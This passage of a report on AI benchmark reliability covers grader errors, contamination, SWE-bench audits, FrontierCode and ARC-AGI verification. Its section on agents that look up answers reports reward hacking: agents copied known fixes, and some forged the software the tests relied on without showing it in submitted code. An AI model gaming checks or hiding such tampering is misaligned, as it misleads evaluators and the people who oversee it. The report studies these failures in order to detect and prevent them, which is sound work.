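Repeating a run shows how much a score varies by chance, but it can't correct for a grader that makes the same mistake every time. An agent might fix a bug correctly but fail because the test requires a function name that nobody mentioned. Another might pass because it copied the fix from the internet.

### Four kinds of error

A *false negative* is a correct solution that the grader rejects. A *false positive* is a wrong solution that the grader accepts, often because the tests don't check all of the work. *Reward hacking* means satisfying the grader without doing the task as its designers intended, for instance by interfering with the test program or looking up the answer. *Contamination* means the model's training data included the task or its answer. A contaminated solution may be correct, but it is poor evidence of how the model would handle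 a new problem.

Grader errors have a predictable effect on scores. Suppose an agent truly solves a share *q* of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share *r* of correct solutions and accepts a share *w* of wrong ones. Then

recorded score = *q* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*) × *w*

If *r* is 10% and *w* is 5%, an agent that solves 80% of the tasks scores 73%. A perfect agent scores only 90%, which is the benchmark's *false ceiling*. The errors also shrink the differences between agents, so a true lead of 10 points appears as 8.5.

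False negatives distort results more as agents improve. Suppose that 5 tasks in 100 have tests that no correct solution can pass. An agent that solves 80% of the other 95 fails 24 tasks in all, 5 of them because of faulty tests. An agent that solves 99% of the other 95 fails about 6, and 5 of those are still due to faulty tests. The same benchmark can therefore rank weak agents reasonably well but be almost useless for strong ones.

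### The Harbor-Index audit

Shi and colleagues needed several rounds of checking to select the 82 difficult tasks of Harbor-Index, because many candidate tasks that looked hard were impossible or unfair.

| Step | Tasks remaining |
|---|---|
| Collect tasks from 54 benchmarks | 6,627 |
| Keep those that three leading models solved in at most 6 of 18 runs | 1,311 |
| Gemini 3 Flash compares the tests with the instructions and reads two to four transcripts per task | 307 |
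| Fourteen human reviewers repeat the check | more than 110 |
| Three senior reviewers choose for difficulty and variety | 100 |
| Senior reviewers examine individual runs, then repair or drop faulty tasks | 82 |

In the human audit, Shi and colleagues rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. The reviewers saw only tasks that strong models usually failed, so that share doesn't apply to the benchmarks as a whole. It may understate how many hard tasks were broken, because the AI auditor, Gemini, had already removed about a thousand. But Gemini was probably too strict. On a sample of 74 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with it on 69 and would have kept the other five, which Gemini had rejected.

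One group of broken tasks came from GAIA2, a benchmark in which events happen while the agent works. In all four GAIA2 tasks that reached the human reviewers, the grader waited for simulated events that never occurred, so every run timed out whatever the agent did. The fault was in Harbor's conversion of the benchmark, which had passed three stages of review. In a task from Spider2, a collection of database problems, the reference answer came from a faulty formula for distances on the globe, so an agent that used the right formula failed.

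Faults like these prompted other researchers to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for benchmark designers. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of that work, faulty set-ups and scoring can shift measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms, so an agent that should score 20% could score 40%.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified consists of bugs that the developers of open-source Python projects already fixed. The agent receives the bug report and the unfixed code, and its repair counts as a success if it passes the tests written for the developers' fix. OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

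OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) advised developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It audited the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

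They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular way of writing the solution. One test imported a function named get_annotation, which does not appear in the bug report, so the test crashed on any working fix that used a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description left out. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three because the original fix had dealt with all three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

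Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the 80.9% record. But some models did pass such problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record improved over those six months.

Prior knowledge helps explain such successes. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which release had introduced it. A well-read programmer might know that too, so OpenAI also looked for knowledge of the benchmark itself. It had GPT-5 question three models from different companies over 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a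 task's ID.

OpenAI didn't report how many tasks were contaminated for each model, so readers can't correct old scores for it. Contamination and narrow tests also make each other worse, because a model that has seen the fix can reproduce the function name the test requires, while a model that solves the problem from scratch has to guess it.

### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has 731 public tasks with longer instructions and larger code changes. Later that year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Scores had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

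The estimate that 30% of the tasks are broken doesn't imply a ceiling of 70%, because "broken" also covers tasks that are too easy and unfair ones that a model can pass by guessing or by knowing the answer. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored 80.3%.

Auditors also found different numbers of faulty tasks in the same set of 731. In OpenAI's audit, AI agents working with a researcher marked 27.4% as broken, and human engineers marked 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 66%. The 66% overstates how many tasks were unfair, because 223 of the 480 changes affected only the grading files. Many of these changes restricted a test run to the relevant code, which prevents crashes and timeouts but may never have changed a particular agent's result.

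The most common fault in the instructions was leaving out a requirement that the tests enforced. In one such task, two agents named an application "Sample.app", as the instructions implied, but the test expected "Sample". Dan and colleagues added the missing rule. They also found tests that were too weak. One task asked for a way to store and retrieve data, but its tests covered only error cases, so a version that neither stored nor retrieved anything passed. The team discarded nearly all the tasks with this problem instead of writing new tests.

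Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks in the revised benchmark, failing about four. Evidently, faulty tasks had caused many of the failures that looked like limits of the models. But the new score isn't directly comparable with the old ones, because agents now receive clearer instructions and can no longer look up the fixes. The repairs also can't remove anything the models learned about these public fixes in training.

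### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Code that passes a sound test of its behavior may still be unfit to use. METR (2026) reports that maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench Verified solutions that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and couldn't revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

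The company Cognition designed FrontierCode to score what maintainers care about. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers built tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, the maintainer lists the faults that would make them refuse a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including style criteria that a language model judges.

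Task writers also test their own graders. Each writes a bad solution and tries to get it accepted, then writes a valid but unusual one to see whether the grader wrongly rejects it. When an agent's function names differ from those in the tests, a language model can adapt the tests to the agent's code. This deals with the get_annotation problem, although the model may make mistakes when adapting the tests.

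Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more criteria that can block a change. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, and Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. They had scored 54.6% and 44.2% on the previous version, so the gap between them grew from about 10 points to 28.

Some of the new criteria cover requirements the instructions don't state. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one place and neighboring code has the same bug, the agent should fix both. OpenAI counted tests of unstated requirements as faults, but it matters whether a competent programmer could infer the requirement from the code. A careful programmer would look for a second copy of a bug, but nobody could infer that a function had to be called get_annotation. Many cases fall between these, and their scores depend on what one maintainer considers obvious.

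An example from Lu and colleagues shows how strict this can be. The task was to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but the solution failed because a later change to the function could send the two parts to different places. That objection is reasonable in a code review, but it means that working code can score zero on FrontierCode.

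Outsiders can't easily check whether the grader is as accurate as Cognition believes, because the company doesn't plan to release the tasks. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, while running the benchmark. In its account of the first version, it says in one place that *false positives* are 81% lower than on SWE-bench Pro, and in another that all *misclassifications* are 81% lower, which would be a different result. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution also differs from the change that the project accepted. Cognition says its reviews often uncovered subtle flaws in the accepted code, including a security hole. Correcting these flaws improves the reference, but it suggests that the benchmark's standard is sometimes higher than the one maintainers apply. Cognition could test this by asking maintainers to review a sample of agents' changes without seeing the scores.

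### Agents that look up the answer

When a benchmark is made from old bugs, the fixes are already public, and better tests can't change that. An agent with internet access may find the fix, and some test computers contained a copy of the project's later history.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often agents retrieved the known fix on SWE-bench Pro. An AI auditor read the transcripts of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, without knowing which had passed. It concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. With the project history sealed and internet access restricted, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Jain works on the coding tool Cursor, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further under the same restrictions, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

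A model may retrieve an answer it didn't need. Retrieved fixes account for 63% of the original 87.1% score, or about 55 points, but sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14 points. Opus could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks by itself. Dan and colleagues found something similar with another frontier model, which had copied fixes from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, the model still solved 237 of them.

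Access to answers can also change the ranking. These are some of Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages:

| Model and effort | Open environment | Sealed environment | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6, max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

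Composer scores higher than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 in the open environment and lower than both in the sealed one. Some of these gaps are small enough for chance to matter, but Opus 4.8's score drops much more than the older Opus 4.6's. The same concern applies to comparisons of harnesses, since better web tools also give an agent better access to the answers.

How often agents look up answers depends on the conditions as well as the model. When Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, the model downloaded the project in question in only 25 of 642 runs. Jain found that attempts became more frequent when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping. An agent that searches the web for a known fix may be doing what an employer would want, but it is a problem if the tester reports the result as skill at repairing bugs.

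Tampering with the grader is harder to excuse. In the original SWE-bench Pro setup, the tests ran on the same computer the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a simple program could get full marks without changing any of the project's code. When network access was blocked, some real agents altered or forged the software components that the tests relied on, and these changes didn't appear in the code they submitted.

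A sudden jump in scores can be a warning sign. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a model that improved by 20% on SWE-bench Pro over one weekend while the company Poolside was training it. The team became suspicious because the model hadn't made the same jump on other benchmarks, and they found that it was looking up answers in project history left on the test computers. During training, this is worse than a misleading score because the model is rewarded for looking up answers and learns to do it more.

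### Practice on lookalike tasks

A model can also benefit from earlier exposure without having seen any of the test's tasks. Gemini 3 Deep Think showed a sign of such exposure when it used the color code from the older ARC puzzles unprompted, calling 3 green and 6 magenta. Someone who knew the ten colors but not which number stood for each would match those two correctly about once in 90 guesses, and would first need to know that the numbers stood for colors.

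If hidden test tasks closely resemble the public ones, hiding them gives little protection against the mass training on similar tasks that *ARC-AGI-3* describes. Suppose every puzzle combines two of 30 possible rules, which gives 435 combinations. A million practice puzzles would cover each combination about 2,300 times on average, so a hidden puzzle would be new only in its details. If puzzles combined four of 200 rules, there would be about 65 million combinations, and a million practice puzzles could cover at most about 1.5% of them. Real puzzles don't divide neatly into rules, but the example shows why *ARC-AGI-3* recommends making hidden tasks differ in kind from anything public.

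Training of this sort isn't necessarily cheating, and it can give a model real skill at a type of puzzle. But it makes a high score weaker evidence that the model can learn unfamiliar things, which is the ability ARC Prize built the puzzles to measure.

### What each check can catch

The easiest check is to submit the reference solution and an empty one to the grader. On the revised SWE-bench Pro, the reference solution passes every task and the empty one fails every task. This check catches a grader that doesn't work at all, but not tests that are too narrow, because they were written around the reference solution.

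Human reviewers can find narrow tests, but OpenAI later found 82 faulty tasks in a set where three engineers had approved each one. It is easier to read a test and judge it fair than to notice every assumption in it. Dan and colleagues checked their rewritten instructions more strictly. An engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution had to solve the task from the new text alone, and the team kept the rewrite only if that solution passed. The whole review took 23 engineers 404 hours.

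AI reviewers cost less than human reviewers and make different mistakes. In OpenAI's audit, people named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, while the AI agents did so in 4.1%. AI reviewers can also raise false alarms. In Dan and colleagues' study, engineers dismissed the complaints about 45 of 200 tasks that an AI audit had flagged. The most common dismissed complaint was that the instructions gave away the solution.

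Replaying the result on a clean computer exposes most tampering. Dan and colleagues copy only the agent's code changes to a fresh machine and run the tests there, so altered software elsewhere on the old machine has no effect. A fix that the agent copied from elsewhere still passes, because it is correct. Replaying an ARC-AGI-3 game likewise confirms that the moves win, but not that the agent worked them out.

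To find copied answers, someone has to read the transcript, or have a model read it, as Jain did. Transcripts show searches and downloads clearly, but they show memorized answers only when the model mentions them, as GPT-5.2 did. A tester who can't see the model's private reasoning may miss that mention.

Hidden tasks are the best protection against memorized and copied answers, but they make grader errors harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro, as could Dan and colleagues, because its tasks and tests were public. For FrontierCode or the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, most users have to rely on the benchmark's owner to find and report faults.

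## Developer-reported and independently verified results

The owner of a hidden benchmark usually also produces its official scores. Readers can't rerun the test, so they need to know how the owner ran it and how much the model's developer could influence the result.

### Self-reported, reproduced, verified, independent

A *self-reported* result comes from the tested system's developer. Someone else *reproduces* the result if they run the same system again and get about the same score. A result is *verified* if a named outside party produced or reproduced it under a published procedure. A tester is *independent* if it gains nothing from a high or low score and the developer can't choose the tasks, edit the report or stop its publication. Independence is a matter of degree, because most testers rely on developers for help or money.

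*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for recording where scores come from, sorts results into first-party, third-party and collaborative ones. It marks a score as first-party-only if every report of it comes from the model's developer. It also records whether a score appears in more than one report, though this is limited evidence for the score because a report can repeat it without a new test. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights. In 22 of them, the developers had copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports. In eight, the developers reran the rival models under one set-up, and eight included at least one third-party evaluation.

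### Who runs the test and who publishes the score

| Arrangement | Who runs it | Tasks | Harness | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's launch page | Developer | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer |
| ARC Prize's community leaderboard | Entrant | Mostly public | Entrant's | Entrant, after a light review |
| ARC Prize, Standard | ARC Prize | Hidden | ARC Prize's | ARC Prize |
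| ARC Prize, Provider Adapter | ARC Prize | Hidden | ARC Prize's, with the provider's context features | ARC Prize |
| ARC Prize, outside agent | ARC Prize | Hidden | Entrant's, open source | ARC Prize |
| Epoch AI's own runs | Epoch AI | Mostly public | Epoch AI's | Epoch AI |

A score published by a developer may have been independently verified. OpenAI's launch page listed GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, but ARC Prize had run the test. Most launch scores have no independent verification. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports that developers supply most scores for leading models and that independent checks follow weeks to months after release. Until then, anyone choosing a model has to rely mainly on the developers' figures.

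### How ARC Prize verifies a score

ARC Prize decides which models to test and limits commercial models to those of companies that earn more than $10 million a month. It reasons that a company with enough customers to earn that much is under pressure to build models that do more than pass benchmarks. For each model, it writes a configuration file with the name, reasoning levels and token limits, then runs the test with code that anyone can read. Its results pages link to replays showing every move. A replay of a hidden game would reveal the game, so in practice outsiders can use replays only to check play on the public games.

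The hidden games have to reach the provider's servers, because the model runs there. ARC Prize therefore requires providers to agree to *zero data retention*, meaning that they keep no record of the tasks. It also turns off web search, since a query could leak part of a task onto the internet, and plans to release a new version of the benchmark roughly every year, before the old tasks are too widely exposed.

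Outside teams can submit open-source agents, but ARC Prize verifies only exceptional entries. The team supplies a notebook that runs with one click. ARC Prize checks the code for anything that would record the tasks or call an unknown service, replaces the public tasks with hidden ones, and runs the notebook with its own accounts. The run must finish within 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000. ARC Prize refunds up to $2,500 of that cost if the agent sets a new high score.

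It then compares the agent's public and semi-private scores and accepts the result if they differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. An agent that scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games would therefore need at least 85% on the semi-private ones. This check can detect an agent built around the public games only if its public score is high, since an agent that scored 14% on the public games and 0% on the semi-private ones would also pass.

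The wide range for ARC-AGI-3 makes sense with so few games. If an agent has an even chance of solving each of 25 public and 55 hidden games, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 12 points. Chance alone would push the difference past 15 points about one time in five. The 3-point range for ARC-AGI-2 looks too strict by the same reasoning. Its semi-private set has 120 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, even before counting chance variation in the public score. The rule could reject half of the honest entries that score near 50%.

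ARC Prize also publicly names all its donors and says they get no early access to hidden tasks and no influence over testing. Board members and staff must disclose any shares in, advisory roles at, or past or pending jobs with a lab whose models ARC Prize tests, and must stay out of decisions about that lab. A panel of three professors, Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra, reviews the testing policy. When ARC Prize announced the verification program, the panel had four members and a mandate to audit the testing process. Under the current policy, the panel does a "high-level review" and doesn't examine every result.

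ARC Prize publishes results for public models within 30 days of finishing the test, and for unreleased models within 30 days after release. Sponsors can't delay publication further. The rule sets no deadline for models that are never released, so a lab could in principle see a poor score, shelve the model and leave the result unpublished.

### What the procedure leaves open

Zero data retention is a contractual promise, and ARC Prize can't inspect a provider's computers to check that it has been kept. ARC Prize acknowledges in its policy that some tasks may leak over time. It also can't see what happens between sending a game screen and receiving a move, so a verified score shows only what the service returned on the day of the test. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model might use tools behind the provider's interface, which it calls a "blackbox".

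ARC Prize monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign of a leak. Whether this works depends on which set is harder, but ARC Prize describes the public games as easier in its paper and harder in its policy. Suppose a leak raises a model's semi-private score from 50% to 60%. If the model scores 65% on easier public games, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 5, and a tester would see the warning. If it scores 40% on harder public games, the gap grows from 10 points to 20, and a tester looking for a narrowing gap would miss the leak.

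The published scores favor the paper's description. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.5% on the semi-private ones, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* says that the public set was easier by design. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on the public games. Both models scored low, so their results don't prove that stronger models would also do better on the public games. The gap between public and semi-private scores also becomes uninformative as both approach 100%.

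The verifier's funding is another concern. Five AI labs were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3 when ARC Prize announced the verification program, and ARC Prize thanked OpenAI for credits that helped pay for testing OpenAI's own o3. Having five rival sponsors is safer than having one, because favoring one would be unfair to the others, but it doesn't protect against decisions that benefit all five. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that no testing organization should depend on any single funder or give AI companies board seats. Under its policy, ARC Prize promises to disclose its donors' names but not the amounts they give, which readers would need to judge how much it depends on any one of them.

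Missing scores are harder to interpret than low ones. ARC Prize's table, with entries up to November 20, 2026, has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1, although both have scores on the two older benchmarks. In its policy, ARC Prize promises to explain why it omits a reasoning level, but it makes no such promise for a whole benchmark, so readers can't tell whether the scores are missing because of cost, timing or something else.

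### Near-perfect scores on public games

In 2026, at least four teams reported scores of 99% or more on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. One used Schema, a harness in which the model writes a program that simulates the game and plans its moves in that simulation. According to the Schema announcement, as quoted by the forum commenter westurner, it scored 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

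Both figures depend on a rule for repeating games. Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed any game that scored below 80, and the team kept the higher score for each game. Sol replayed its weak games at a higher reasoning effort. An agent that scores 100% on a game half the time and 40% the other half averages 70%. Under this rule its expected score is 85%, even if it plays no better on the second run. The team fixed the rule in advance and disclosed it, but the 99% score combines two models and includes second runs, whereas ARC Prize gives a model one run.

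NVIDIA's result involves more changes at once. NVIDIA built its agent, AVO, to speed up programs for graphics processors. AVO has lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects it when it gets stuck. With Claude Opus 5, it completed all 183 public levels for a score of 100%. In the subtitle of its post, NVIDIA presents this as a rise from "a 30% model baseline", but later in the post it rightly warns against attributing the difference to AVO. ARC Prize measured the 30% on hidden games with its own harness and high reasoning effort, while NVIDIA used public games, a different agent and a different effort setting.

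Opus 5's score on the same public games with the Standard harness would be a better baseline. That score was probably above 30% if the public games are easier. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that, without AVO, the model had already completed five public games that no earlier model had beaten.

NVIDIA's closer comparison is with VISTA, another agent that completed the public set with Opus 5. AVO finished the same levels in 6,624 actions, about 12% fewer than VISTA's 7,542. The agents differ in memory, in how they show the game to the model and in many other ways, so the saving can't be attributed to any single difference. The result is useful for comparing agents on known games, but NVIDIA reports no score on hidden games.

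*100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes another perfect score, by an agent running GPT-5.6, as "verified by an official ARC scorecard". "Verified" has a weaker sense here, because any developer can generate official scorecards, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*. A scorecard shows that an agent won certain levels in a certain number of actions, but not what it knew beforehand or how many earlier attempts its developers discarded. An ARC Prize program that replays recorded human moves also scores 100%.

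In Bedi's project, an agent running the cheaper Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 after reading manuals that the GPT-5.6 agent had written. Passing on knowledge this way is useful in practice, but ARC-AGI-3 counts actions to measure how quickly a player learns an unfamiliar game, and the manuals supply much of what the player would otherwise have to learn.

*Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, by Strands Agents, reports the fourth result, from an agent that wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. The four systems are very different, but all score at or near the maximum, so the public set can no longer be used to rank them. Public-game scores on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* still range widely and include 20.5%, 63.1% and 78.4%.

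### The tested model and the released one

A verified result applies only to the version of the model tested. On ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize measured 76% for o3-preview with the smaller computing budget and 53% for the released o3 at medium effort. Both results were sound, but anyone who bought access to o3 because of the o3-preview result got a different model.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released model differed from the preview in several ways. The released model could read images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Users couldn't buy as much computing per task as the preview had used. OpenAI also said it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but hadn't trained the released model directly on those tasks. With so many changes, nobody can say how much each contributed to the drop. In BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's Wenda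 Zhou says the company had optimized the released version for speed and real-world use, which could produce benchmark "disparities".

Developers can also change launch-day figures without releasing a new model. OpenAI published its page on GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, then withdrew it and republished it with different numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. On the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, but the figure for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, so Astra's lead went from about 10 points to about 20 and then to about 15.

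OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimate. Some of the revisions helped Anthropic's models. OpenAI also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it might restore the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy.

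Astra's reported ARC-AGI-3 score also rose, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to more than 99.9% on the live page. ARC Prize's results suggest that OpenAI switched from one verified score to another. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, and OpenAI states on its page that its scores are "the maximum at any effort".

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that higher scores help their marketing. They also found that OpenAI's technical document on Astra didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test, so outsiders can't calculate the score's uncertainty. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI considers late revisions normal because settings keep changing until launch, but he wants companies to state what changed in the test whenever they revise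 a score.

### The same model in an outside harness

According to figures that Zhang and colleagues collected, xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent, a harness developed outside xAI, and 72% to 75% with xAI's own harness. xAI may have inflated its score, or SWE-agent may have limited the model's performance. Readers can't tell which from these figures, because the two results differ in both harness and tester.

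A more careful outside test can narrow the gap between developer-reported and independently measured scores. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon's AWS AI Labs tried to reproduce developers' published scores with their own harness. They tested models from seven families on four coding and command-line benchmarks, with five runs each, and counted every failure against the model, including failures caused by their own equipment. Of 66 published scores, 44 fell within the 95% confidence interval of the team's result, 17 fell below it and only five fell above it. In the 17 lower cases, the model did better in the team's harness than its developer had reported.

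Four of those five were on SWE-bench Pro, where the test computers contained the projects' later history. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this leak can raise a score by up to 6.9%. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from agents that found the fix in that history, though the comparison alone doesn't prove it.

The study is good evidence that developers' coding scores are usually attainable, but the harness wasn't identical for every model. Gupta and colleagues told Claude models to aim for a set number of tool calls, such as 50 or more, which made them check their assumptions more often. The same instruction led Gemini and Grok models to make empty calls until they reached the number, so the team encouraged those models to use tools without giving a target. Grok 4.20 also confused line numbers with the text of a file, so the team turned line numbers off. An outside tester who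 used the Claude instructions for every model would have underestimated Grok without any obvious sign of the error.

### How large the average gap is

In *Close, But How Close?*, a project from the research fellowship SPAR, Donahue compared developers' scores for many models with outside scores for the same models and benchmarks. Donahue found that developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with no statistically distinguishable difference in this gap between US and Chinese labs.

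The 5.0 figure is an average difference between paired scores, which can differ for reasons other than exaggeration. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that a language model did much of the matching and that some pairs came from openly different test methods. Only 15 benchmarks had enough data, and the project's own audit listed 27 problems with the method, including a bias toward reasoning models in choosing which version to match. The page also presents a pair with a 0.2-point gap as typical of the average, which contradicts the 5.0 figure. Until someone resolves that contradiction, the figure is better read as an indication of the direction of the difference than as a correction to subtract from a developer's score.

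Epoch AI made a smaller but cleaner comparison on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It used each developer's best model among those it had tested itself.

| Model | Developer's figure | Epoch AI's figure | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
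| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. For a single model, that says little, because the standard errors of 2 to 3 points could hide a gap of 4 or more. The average is more informative. It is 0.7 points, with a margin of about 2 points either way if the errors are independent, so a typical gap of 5 points on this test is very unlikely. (Mistral's figure came from a third party that the company endorsed. Without it, the average is 1.1 points.)

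GPQA needs no tools and very little harness, so developers and outside testers can differ on only a few settings. Even so, an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% in Anthropic's test and 55% across Epoch AI's 16 runs, a gap Epoch AI attributed to different settings. Interactive benchmarks require testers to choose many more settings, so the gaps will probably be larger unless the outside tester works as hard on the harness as Gupta and colleagues did.

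The gap between developer-reported and independent scores on SWE-bench Pro is misleading because it partly reflects progress between models. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, reports developers' scores of up to 80.0% alongside a best result of about 59% to 61% in tests by the data company Scale. But Scale hadn't yet tested the newest models, including Claude Fable 5, which scored 80.0%.

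### When the outside tester gets it wrong

A developer's score can be too high because the developer chose favorable conditions, and an outside tester's score can be too low because the tester missed those conditions. Failing to bring out an ability a model has is called *under-elicitation*. Suppose a model would score 70% in a typical well-run test, but its developer reports 72% from a favorable run and an outside tester gets 66% because of a faulty connection. The favorable run accounts for only 2 points of the 6-point gap, and the faulty connection accounts for the other 4.

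Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes how such faults arise, often at companies that host models for others. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, and others enforced a lower token limit than they advertised. Requests to one host lost the reasoning-effort setting on the way, so an open OpenAI model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. A tester who saw only those results might have concluded that extra reasoning did not help the model.

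The interface used to connect to a model can affect its score even when nothing is broken. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the general-purpose one that many testers use. OpenAI reported a difference of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from a similar change.

Serving bugs affect new models most. Epoch AI found that hosts served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than older models, and that developers and hosts usually fix such bugs over time. But readers want independent results as soon as a model comes out. ARC Prize had little time before the launch of Claude Opus 5, so it tested the model on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort. The verified score of 30.2% may therefore not be the highest the model could reach in the Standard harness.

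Testers must decide how to score tasks that a model doesn't answer. At medium effort, o3 returned answers to 93 of ARC Prize's 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong and reported 53%. Leaving them out would have given 57%. At high effort, the model answered only 37 tasks and got 82% of them right. With 63 answers missing, its full score could have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%. ARC Prize noticed that answers that came back earlier were more often right, which meant 82% was probably too high, and kept the result off the leaderboard.

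OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of difficulties with its equipment. A model that solves 70% of those 477 could score between about 67% and 71% on all 500, depending on how many of the other 23 it solves.

Epoch AI tries to reproduce a known score before trusting a new set-up. This catches faults that lower the score, but a tester who stops looking for mistakes once the result matches the developer's will overlook any that raise the score, such as a leaked answer that both parties left in place.

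*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that outside organizations run every benchmark reported in a model release, as groups like Apollo and METR already do for some safety tests. Developers could also give an outside organization their internal tests to run on several companies' models, without making the questions public. Testing before release would shorten the wait for independent scores and let the developer point out a wrong setting before the scores are published. But it would also make testers more dependent on the developer for early access, so their right to publish disappointing results would have to be agreed before the first run.

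## What a report must disclose and how to compare two reports

An outside tester's report is little more useful than a developer's launch page if it omits the harness, the limits or the number of runs. Researchers and governments have written several lists of what testers should disclose, but nearly all are voluntary and most cover agents only briefly.

### Disclosure standards and their legal force

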